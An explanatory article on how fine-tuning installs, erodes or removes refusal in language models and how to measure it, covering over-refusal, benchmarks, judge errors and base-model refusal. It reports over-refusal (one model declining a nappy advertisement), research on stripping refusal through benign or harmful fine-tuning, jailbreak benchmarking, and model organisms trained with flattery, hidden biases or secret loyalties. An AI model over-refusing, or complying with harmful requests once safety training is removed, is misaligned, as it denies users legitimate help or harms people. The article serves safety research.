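# Why refusal and other safety behaviours can be hard to install or remove by fine-tuning

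## What it means to install or remove a behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that can already produce fluent text. Developers use it to change how the model behaves, including how it formats its answers, how warmly it writes, and which requests it turns down. A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines a request, here because the request is harmful.

A short round of fine-tuning is often enough to change a model's tone, but its effect on refusal is less predictable. Developers can usually get a model to decline more often, but they have trouble getting it to decline only where it should. Later training on harmless data can weaken refusal, yet parts of it can survive training designed to remove it. Whether refusal resists fine-tuning depends on whether the aim is to strengthen or weaken it, on the training data, and on how refusal is measured.

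To *install* a behaviour is to train a model so that it shows the behaviour on inputs outside the training data. If a model refuses only the exact requests it was trained to refuse, refusal has not been installed. To *erode* a behaviour is to weaken it through later training that has some other aim, and to *remove* it is to weaken it through training intended to do so.

### The stages of training

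In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, how to rob a bank. The model answered that it could not fulfil the request, a response it had learned through several rounds of training.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2025) describes giving a large Llama base model an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with fragments of web text about executive orders and gambling law. A chat model, which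 is a base model trained further as an assistant, answered in two sentences. Given the bank request, a base model might continue with a heist story, a news report or a list of steps. It does not consistently decline. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports almost no refusal in base models and reliable refusal in the versions with assistant training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model learns to reproduce given responses, so a developer who wants refusal pairs the bank request with a written refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises:

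$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\log p_\theta\big(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $x_i$ is the request in example $i$, and $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of its response, which has $n_i$ tokens. The term $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token, given the request and the earlier response tokens. The examples mix ordinary exchanges with harmful requests and their refusals. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to "I can't help with that" after the bank request. The formula does not specify which feature of the request made refusal the right response. The word "rob", the imperative phrasing and the criminal purpose could each explain the refusal in this one example equally well, and only the rest of the data can distinguish between them.

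In preference training, the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. For the bank request, the refusal is the better response and the robbery plan is the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a reward model, a second model trained on preference pairs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open model, describes preference pairs for safety in which the better response is a safe reply rather than an unsafe one on harmful prompts, and a real answer rather than a needless refusal on safe prompts. Lambert points out that SFT pushes the model towards one fixed response token by token, while preference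 training works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining followed by SFT, preference tuning and RL. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's SFT and preference tuning stages, and reports that they use 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the SFT examples, or about 0.5%.

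Post-training seems to make a model's answers to harmful requests much safer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after each training stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, and counted an answer as unsafe if it gave substantive help. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), rose again after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning (RL). On a second set of requests, AILuminate, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT and finished at 9.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from SFT, and the later stages reversed a little of it. The base model did not necessarily refuse the other 61% of SORRY-Bench requests, because a rambling, unhelpful continuation also counts as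 safe.

Much of the research on refusal uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix $W$, LoRA trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. The shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$ is the *rank*, which limits the changes $BA$ can make to $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million.

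Whether a study uses LoRA or full fine-tuning can affect its result. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA damaged refusal much less than full fine-tuning did when the training set was small, but that this protection weakened as the set grew. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found roughly the same results with LoRA ranks 16 and 64, but could not check them against full fine-tuning because of hardware memory limits. A finding from LoRA alone is therefore weak evidence about what full fine-tuning would do.

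### Demonstrations and documents

The stages differ in how the model learns, and the training text can differ in whether it shows a behaviour or describes it. A *demonstration* is a conversation in which the assistant displays the behaviour, for example by declining when a user asks how to rob a bank. A *document* might be a magazine article reporting that a certain assistant turns down requests for help with robberies. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on large numbers of such generated documents, as if they were extra pretraining text. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used 40,000 of them per implanted fact, each about 500 tokens long.

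In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used two methods to install the same 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a country. They trained one set of models on 3,000 demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary conversations, and another on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which an assistant named PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. With both methods, every trained model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. The researchers told each model at test time that it was PRISM-4, so the result concerns a named persona, the character a model presents in its replies.

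Developers also combine training on documents with training on chats. In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal research update, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about the traits it was meant to have and then on chats that displayed them. The team credited the chats with making the traits robust. Anthropic has also used synthetic documents and chat transcripts in experiments on reducing misaligned behaviour in Claude.

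A model has to generalise further from documents than from demonstrations. An article about an assistant that declines to help robbers contains no user turn followed by a refusal. It can change the model's behaviour only if the model connects the assistant described with its own replies, and the general description with the particular request it receives.

### Refusal as a conditional behaviour

A warm tone suits nearly every reply. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation. A blunt answer tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, while a warm one opens with sympathy and then gives much the same advice. The training examples all favour the warm answer, and a model that learns from them to be warm everywhere has learned roughly what the developer wanted.

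A preference is narrower. If a developer trains a model to name the owl as its favourite animal, the preference shows only when somebody asks about it. The question is easy to recognise from its wording and the answer is always the same word, so the model does not have to make a judgement.

To refuse correctly, a model must recognise that a request is harmful, decline it, and still answer harmless requests that look similar. "How do banks train tellers to handle a robbery?" shares its subject with a request for help robbing a bank, and so does a novelist's request for a heist scene. Refusing harmless requests like these is called *over-refusal*, and a model that has learned to decline whenever robbery comes up will do it often. Harmful requests can also be hard to recognise because they may contain no alarming words.

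Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that when a behaviour should depend on a trigger, a model may produce it unconditionally, and a high score on the triggering inputs would not reveal this. They therefore measure how often the behaviour appears on inputs that should bring it out (the target rate) and on matched inputs that should not (the counterfactual rate). A model that refuses everything has a perfect target rate and the worst possible counterfactual rate. The counterfactual rate hardly matters for a behaviour that is meant to appear everywhere, such as a cheerful tone.

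The condition that triggers refusal can also differ slightly from the intended one. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined what information refusal depends on inside four models. Refusal tracked harmfulness in two of them and moral content more broadly in a third, while the fourth was indeterminate. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal were nearly unrelated, with a cosine of 0.16, where 1 means identical. Recognising harm and declining are therefore at least partly separate inside that model, and training could change either one without the other.

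### Four claims about resistance

If "refusal resists fine-tuning" means that the refusal rate is hard to raise, the claim looks weak in general. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work in which using refusals for about 5% of the training examples was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. Unsafe answers also fell between the base Olmo 3 model and its SFT version, which is further evidence against the claim. Both results cover only harmful requests, and a model could achieve them by refusing far too often.

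It can also mean that refusal is hard to install *selectively*, which is a better-supported worry. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that the instruction tuning which made models safer also made them refuse more harmless prompts. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, reproduced the problem in two-layer models. These models learned to copy either the first or the last token of a short string, with worked examples in the input to show which task applied. The researchers then trained the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Refusal spread to the other task if pretraining had mixed the two evenly from the start, but spread very little if one task had dominated early pretraining.

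The difference came from the circuits formed during pretraining. In the evenly trained models, disabling the second attention layer reduced accuracy to 51.9% on one task and 42.9% on the other. In the unevenly trained models, disabling it reduced accuracy to 2.06% on one task but left it at 99.1% on the other. These are toy models with harmless tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much over-refusal in a real chat model comes from shared circuits. But the results make it plausible that good refusal data will sometimes fail because of the model being fine-tuned.

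A different claim is that refusal is hard to install through indirect data, such as documents that describe an assistant's conduct. This could be true even if demonstrations install refusal easily. *AuditBench* shows that training on documents can install flattery or a hidden loyalty, but not whether it can install refusal. A fair test would change only the kind of text and keep the behaviour, starting model and measure the same.

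The remaining claim is that refusal, once present, is hard to erode or remove. For the bank request, this depended on the training data. After Cao and colleagues trained the Llama model for 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 general instructions, none of them harmful, it responded to the request by laying out a heist. It still refused after the same amount of training on school-level maths problems.

Plaut found that safety training persisted much better in agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), where 84% of its gains survived a later round of training for helpfulness. But safety there mostly meant taking care over legitimate tasks, such as not deleting important files when a user asks for more disk space, so the result is evidence about safety behaviour more broadly and only indirectly about refusal. Plaut presents it as a finding from a new setting that doesn't contradict the work on chat,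 which seems right.

These claims are largely independent. In the same model, refusal could be easy to increase, hard to confine to harmful requests, impossible to install by training on documents, and quick to erode. Each claim needs its own test, so the sections below treat them separately.

### Shallow and stubborn

Researchers have called safety training shallow, but there is also evidence that something about it is hard to remove. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a base model's output mainly over the first few tokens, enough to start a refusal. If the reply to the bank request begins "I can't", it continues as a refusal, but if something makes it begin "Step one", the model tends to continue with the plan. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 100 harmless training examples broke refusal,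 and 10 safety examples then restored it.

A model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally after fine-tuning has removed most of its refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes an attempt to remove refusal by training three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with most harmful requests, but a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, still told harmful requests from harmless ones with a score above 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Cao and colleagues found that this distinction also survived training on harmless data in all 138 of their fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

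Much of the paradox goes away because "shallow" describes the model's reply, while "stubborn" describes its information about the request. A model can keep that information and stop acting on it. It is also doubtful how much of the information comes from safety training, because Guo and colleagues argue that models acquire representations of harmful content during pretraining and that safety training mostly connects them to refusal. A probe that still works may only show that the model has kept information it had before it was trained to refuse.

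*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) says that resistance to fine-tuning comes entirely from pretraining. In its account, models tend to keep what they learned then, and training that reverses the fine-tuning quickly returns them to it. This kind of resistance would make refusal easier to remove, because refusal is usually learned after pretraining.

Some evidence suggests that a trace of refusal itself survives fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues read off which words each layer of a fine-tuned model favoured. On harmful requests, the signal for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words now rose earlier and ended higher.

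## Measuring whether a behaviour has been installed

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on written refusals, and the model then declines 97 of 100 harmful requests. That figure alone does not show that the training worked. The model may have declined 90 of them before the training, or it may now decline many harmless requests too. It may also have stopped giving coherent answers to anything.

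### Target rate and counterfactual rate

Wang and colleagues work with *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a known behaviour so that they can test methods for finding it. For a model $M_\theta$, they write the target rate as

$$r(M_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{trig}}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{M_\theta(x) \in \mathcal{Y}_{\text{tgt}}(x)\}\big]$$

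Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{trig}}$ is the distribution of inputs with the triggering feature, and $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{tgt}}(x)$ is the set of responses that count as showing the behaviour on input $x$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the model's response is in that set and 0 otherwise. The counterfactual rate has the same form but uses inputs $\mathcal{D}_{\text{cff}}$ that lack the feature:

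$$r_c(M_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{cff}}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{M_\theta(x) \in \mathcal{Y}_{\text{tgt}}(x)\}\big]$$

For refusal, $r$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests and $r_c$ is the over-refusal rate on harmless look-alikes.

Test prompts that should not trigger the behaviour have to closely resemble those that should. A model that declines every mention of robbery will still answer questions about pasta, so a set of cooking questions would miss the problem. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions, such as choosing rheumatoid arthritis whenever the patient was a woman, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, they tested 50 questions with the trigger and 50 without it, changing only that one feature, such as the patient's sex.

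A model passed on the gender bias if its target rate was at least 75% and its counterfactual rate at most 5%. For age and race, the target rate had to be at least 60% and the counterfactual rate at most 30%. A counterfactual limit of zero would make no sense for these two, because an older patient sometimes needs aggressive treatment, and the original model already chose that option on 22.8% of the counterfactual age questions. Across all training methods and settings, 163 of 603 models passed.

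### Damage to the rest of the model

A model can meet both limits and still be badly damaged. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two models showed the same quirk about 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself endlessly in ordinary conversation. They therefore also compare each trained model with the original on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and chat quality (MT-Bench), and on questions about the subject of the training.

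Researchers check for unnatural output in two ways. First, they give a language model worked maths answers from the trained and original models, then have it identify which model wrote a new answer. Accuracy near 50% is no better than chance. Second, they take the average difference between the two models' internal activations on ordinary web text, translate it into words, and measure the share of those words that relate to the trained behaviour. A high share means the training left traces in the activations even on unrelated text.

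These checks also guard against mistaking a broken model for a resistant one. When Wang and colleagues trained the race bias by DPO alone, the target rate was 17.0%, but 70.3% of the responses contained no readable answer. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response brought the target rate to 64.7% and cut the share without a readable answer to 1.7%. The low rate came from a poor training setup and was not evidence that the behaviour was hard to install.

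Among models that passed, DPO reduced accuracy on general medical questions less than SFT did. The DPO models kept 87.5% of the original model's accuracy for the age bias, 98.8% for race and 96.0% for gender, compared with 74.1%, 89.1% and 79.1% for the SFT models. Wang and colleagues suspected that DPO's built-in penalty for drifting from the original model explained the gap, but adding a similar penalty to SFT barely changed the accuracy, so the cause is still unclear. Mixing in general chat data made the models' reasoning easier to tell from the original's in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the chat data's formatting and style.

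Merging the trained weights back towards the original ones reduced the damage further:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{tgt}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

$W_0$ holds the original weights and $W_{\text{tgt}}$ the weights after training, so $q = 1$ keeps the full effect of training and $q = 0$ undoes it. In one model with the age bias, the target rate at $q = 0.8$ was about the same as at $q = 1$, and it fell below the threshold only when $q$ was 0.6 or lower. Across the whole range of merges, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original's. Merged DPO models had the best combined scores on all three biases, though for race and gender their lead over plain DPO was at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. These models learned to pick an option in a multiple-choice test, and merging may preserve refusal less well.

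### Why the starting rate matters

Chat models usually refuse most plainly harmful requests before any further fine-tuning, while a quirk such as naming a particular favourite animal starts near zero. Suppose training raises the refusal rate from 90% to 97% and the rate of a quirk from 1% to 40%. The quirk gained 39 percentage points and refusal gained 7, but refusal could have gained at most 10.

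Log-odds allow a fairer comparison of rates. The log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They are 0 at 50% and grow without limit as $p$ approaches 100%.

| Behaviour | Before | After | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 97% | 2.20 | 3.48 | 1.28 |
| Quirk | 1% | 40% | −4.60 | −0.41 | 4.19 |

The quirk still moved further than refusal, but about 3 times as far instead of nearly 6. To match its gain, refusal would have to reach 99.8%, and a test with 200 harmful requests is too small to distinguish that reliably from 99%. A small measured gain in refusal may therefore reflect the limits of the test more than the effect of the training.

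Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so analysts often add half a response to the counts of refusals and non-refusals. Near either extreme, a single response also changes them more. With 200 requests, one extra refusal adds about 0.19 to the log-odds at a 97% refusal rate, but only 0.02 at 50%.

A larger gain in log-odds also does not mean that the training was harder. To pass in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the gender bias had to rise from 4.4% to 75%, a gain of 4.18, and the age bias from 29.6% to 60%, a gain of 1.27. Yet the gender bias needed the gentlest training of the three. One possible reason is that its answer was always the same diagnosis, while the age bias required the model to identify the most aggressive treatment. A fair comparison between refusal and a quirk would need the same model, similar amounts of training and a common scale.

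### Selective refusal

Imagine a test of selectivity with 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless look-alikes:

| Requests refused | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 (90%) | 190 (95%) | +5 | +0.75 |
| Harmless | 10 (5%) | 60 (30%) | +25 | +2.10 |

Training added 10 correct refusals and 50 wrong ones, so a developer who tested only the harmful requests would see a modest success and miss the increase in over-refusal. If we treat the before and after results as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on each change is about 5 points for the harmful requests and 7 for the harmless ones. The gain on harmful requests might be due to chance, but the rise in over-refusal is almost certainly real.

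The gap in log-odds between the two rows measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests. It fell from 5.14 before training to 3.79 afterwards, so the model now separates them less well. If training had raised the log-odds of refusal by the same amount on every request, the gap would have stayed the same.

Real models vary widely on both rates. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance (giving unsafe content in response to a harmful prompt) in 21 open models. The two rates were practically uncorrelated (−0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.80% and 0.16%, so a model can refuse fewer harmless prompts without giving more unsafe answers. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, at 40.70% and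 11.70%.

### Tests of refusal

Three widely used tests measure somewhat different things. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring the pair of rates above. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts made by small edits, such as replacing the process with a person. The researchers sorted responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes replies that decline at first and then answer anyway.

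*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours and no harmless prompts that resemble them. A response counts as a safety failure if the model clearly tries to do what the prompt describes, even if it does so badly, for example by writing code with errors, or adds a warning to a harmful answer.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to measure how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts, and a language model scores each response as

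$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The term "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. A willing answer with ratings of 0.75 and 0.5 scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer that is completely vague and unconvincing.

If fine-tuning makes a model less capable, its StrongREJECT score can fall even if it refuses no more often. A poor plan for robbing a bank might score close to zero on StrongREJECT, count as a failed attack on HarmBench, and be full compliance by XSTest's definitions. StrongREJECT's score suits a developer who cares about the harm an answer could do, but someone who wants to know whether fine-tuning installed refusal needs the refusal term reported separately.

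### Errors in scoring

Few researchers read every response. The simplest alternative is a keyword detector, which labels a response as a refusal if it contains phrases such as "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, and their detector counted the sympathetic answer as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry". Keyword detectors also miss refusals with unexpected wording. Human annotators found that a Mistral model with a safety prompt fully refused 87.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and partly refused another 9%, but the detector counted only 67% of the responses as refusals.

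The opposite mistake is to count any text without a refusal phrase as compliance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that people had altered to get past refusal. For one kind of alteration, keyword matching counted 96.0% of the attempts as successful, while a language model using StrongREJECT's scoring instructions counted 2.7%. Many of the responses just restated the request. Keyword errors are a particular concern after fine-tuning because training on new refusals can change a model's wording without changing how often it declines.

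A model judge, a language model that labels another model's responses, is usually more accurate than refusal-phrase matching. In a comparison by Mazeika and colleagues, phrase matching agreed with human labels 69.9% of the time, GPT-4 88.4%, and their own trained classifier 93.2%. But a judge that is accurate on average can be inaccurate on a particular task. GPT-4 labelled 72.5% of one Llama 2 setup's responses to XSTest's unsafe prompts as full refusals, while annotators labelled 97.5% that way. It also refused to label 11 of the most harmful responses from another model. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, similarly reports that one judge's safety filter blocked many of the misaligned cases.

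Judges also err in different directions. Three of the judges in *UDHRBench* missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and another did the reverse. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, checked its judge against human labels on 855 responses that drew on memory. The judge labelled 287 of them unsafe, while the human annotator labelled 177 unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are worse at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance than at spotting explicit harm such as violence.

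Fine-tuning changes the style of a model's responses, so a judge whose errors depend on style can distort a comparison of the model before and after training. A constant error would largely cancel out. The best safeguard is to label a sample of responses from both models by hand. A second judge also helps, though Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges agreed well on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance.

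Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens a model was allowed to generate shifted measured success rates by up to 30%. A short limit can cut off an answer that follows an initial refusal, so the limit should be the same before and after training.

### Repeated samples and training seeds

A model that refuses a request once may still comply when asked again, because most chat systems choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 1% and $K$ is 90, that chance is about 60%.

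Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat. With one response per request, the judge found no harmful answers. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of these may be the judge's errors, because more responses give it more chances to make a mistake. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature and the number of samples.

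Training is partly random. The *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of LoRA's added weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 in one setup when only the seed changed. A five-point difference between two datasets could therefore easily be luck if there was only one training run on each. Wang and colleagues trained every configuration with three seeds, which is enough to catch a fluke but gives only a rough idea of the spread. Extra test prompts make each model's score more precise, but they don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

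### Testing outside the training data

New prompts from the same template as the training data are a weak test of whether training has installed refusal. Wang and colleagues trained on synthetic medical questions and tested on questions from public benchmarks. They also trained the model to give only the letter of its answer and then tested it with instructions to reason step by step, so both the questions and the response format differed from training.

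For refusal, a developer could leave a whole topic out of the training data and test on it, for example by training on robbery and fraud and testing on harassment or disinformation. The harmless look-alikes should also include topics left out of training, because a model may learn to answer questions about bank security while still refusing harmless questions about poisons. It also helps to use a different judge from the one that selected the training data. Mazeika and colleagues similarly provide separate classifiers for development and final testing, so that nobody improves a method by exploiting the final classifier's errors.

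Changing a prompt's format can have a surprisingly large effect on whether a model refuses. Röttger and colleagues found that tiny changes to a prompt could turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, discuss a starker case, in which refusal can weaken even when the text is identical and only its division into tokens changes. XSTest consists of single English sentences, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how a model will behave in long conversations.

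A model that refuses unsafe requests in English may have learned to refuse them only in English. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, generally found higher refusal rates when unsafe prompts were translated into English.

### A checklist

A developer can reasonably call refusal, or another conditional behaviour, installed if:

- the target rate passes a threshold chosen before training and clearly exceeds the original model's rate on the same inputs;
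- the counterfactual rate on close look-alikes stays below its own limit, and the log-odds gap between the two rates has widened;
- general ability is close to the original model's, and few responses are incoherent;
- hand labels on responses from before and after training support the automatic scores;
- the result holds across at least three training seeds and repeated samples at a realistic temperature;
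- it also holds in a format, a topic and a language that the training data did not contain.

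## Training directly on examples of refusal

Fine-tuning on written refusals is the most direct way to install refusal, though base models already decline some harmful requests before this training.

### Refusal in base models

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and the chat models built from them. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. Researchers had commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning.

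The gap between harmful and harmless requests on the log-odds scale was already 3.4 in the base models and grew to 5.7 in the chat models. However, the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, so the 3% figure is weak evidence of how the models treat harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot refusals in their training data. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were both released after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and such text began to spread across the web. LLaMA 1 is a useful check because Meta collected its web data before then. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long, moralising ones. When Kissane and colleagues pushed LLaMA 1 towards refusal by adding a direction to its activations, it often responded that it did not understand the request or could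 not do it, which they called "incompetent refusals". Their method counted phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals, so some of LLaMA 1's refusals may reflect confusion.

In the discussion under *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, readers disputed whether the two newer models were really base models. One pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, the next version of Qwen, had put synthetic text and instruction data into its pretraining, and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. Kissane and colleagues accepted this as a limitation. A further test used Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data are public and older than ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests, and 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of those refusals were incompetent. Another reader suggested, more simply, that assistants in ordinary text often decline bad requests, so a model that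 predicts an assistant's next line will sometimes decline too.

Chatbot text therefore seems to explain why newer refusals are polished better than why they occur. The method Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) used in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* could test this properly. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of a base model's training data and retrained the model. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then led it to reason through maths problems, and its accuracy with that opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. They also found that different opening words led a base model to refuse or comply, and that these behaviours corresponded to different types of training data. Removing chatbot refusals from the data and retraining would show how much of a base model's refusal depends on them.

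In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that newer base models refused harmful requests at different rates, with Llama-3-8B refusing 48%, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. *How I Aligned Your Model*, by contrast, reports almost no refusal in base models. Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% suggests that the prompt format could account for much of this disagreement, so developers should test the base model with the format that the trained model will use.

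Yu and colleagues also searched each base model for a small set of neurons that could produce refusal by itself. The models refused every harmful request in a test set when under 1% of the candidate neurons were active, and none when only those neurons were disabled. This is good evidence that base models already contain neurons that fine-tuning can use to produce refusal. It is weaker evidence that the models can refuse selectively, because the search rewarded the neurons for producing refusals but not for answering harmless requests.

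Some developers raise the base rate deliberately. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a form of pretraining that includes regular reflections on safety. It cut the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant cut it to 1.0%. But training this early does not guarantee that a model will refuse only harmful requests. SafeLM, an earlier model with safety training in its pretraining, declined to design a nappy advertisement because it would not help with anything about children's products.

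Given these base rates, a developer who trains a model to refuse is partly strengthening an existing tendency, and one who wants a helpful-only model cannot rely on leaving refusals out of the fine-tuning data.

### Stock refusals and reasons

A typical refusal in a training set opens with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", then gives reasons, for example that counterfeiting money is illegal and carries severe penalties. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested what models learn from each part.

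They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The harmful requests stayed the same, but the replies to them contained either the stock sentence alone, the reasons alone, or both. Every resulting model answered at most 6% of the requests in two sets of plainly harmful prompts. The models differed far more on XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble harmful ones. These are the shares of safe prompts that each model refused:

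| Base model | Stock sentence only | Reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 29% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 25% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 35% | 63% |

When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both parts apologised and warned about harm, while the one trained on reasons alone gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on reasons alone replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, and suggested professional help for problems with the home. The judge counted this reply as a refusal because it withheld the instructions, but a keyword detector would probably have missed it because the model never said it was declining.

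For harmless prompts, the judge used a strict standard that counted partial answers and answers buried in warnings as refusals. It put the over-refusal rate of the Llama model trained on reasons at 29%, compared with 26% from human annotators and 19% from a looser judge. The absolute rates therefore depend on what counts as a refusal, although a second strict judge, GPT-5.1, ranked reasons alone and the two versions with a stock sentence in the same order.

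The advantage of training on reasons does not come from their length. Kim and Kim cut each set of reasons to its first sentence, which made the replies about as short as the stock refusals. The Llama model trained on these shorter replies refused 26% of the safe prompts, slightly fewer than with the full reasons.

The content of the reasons did affect how often the Llama model refused safe prompts. It refused 20% of them when the reasons named the requested action, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and 34% when the reasons referred only to "this kind of behavior".

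### How a fixed opening encourages shortcuts

The SFT loss suggests why starting every refusal with nearly the same sentence is a problem. The model only has to learn when to start that sentence, and the word "kill" is easier to detect than an intention to kill someone. The rest of the sentence is predictable once it has begun, so the model learns almost nothing more about the request from it. If the reply instead begins by naming counterfeiting, the model has to identify what the user wants to do.

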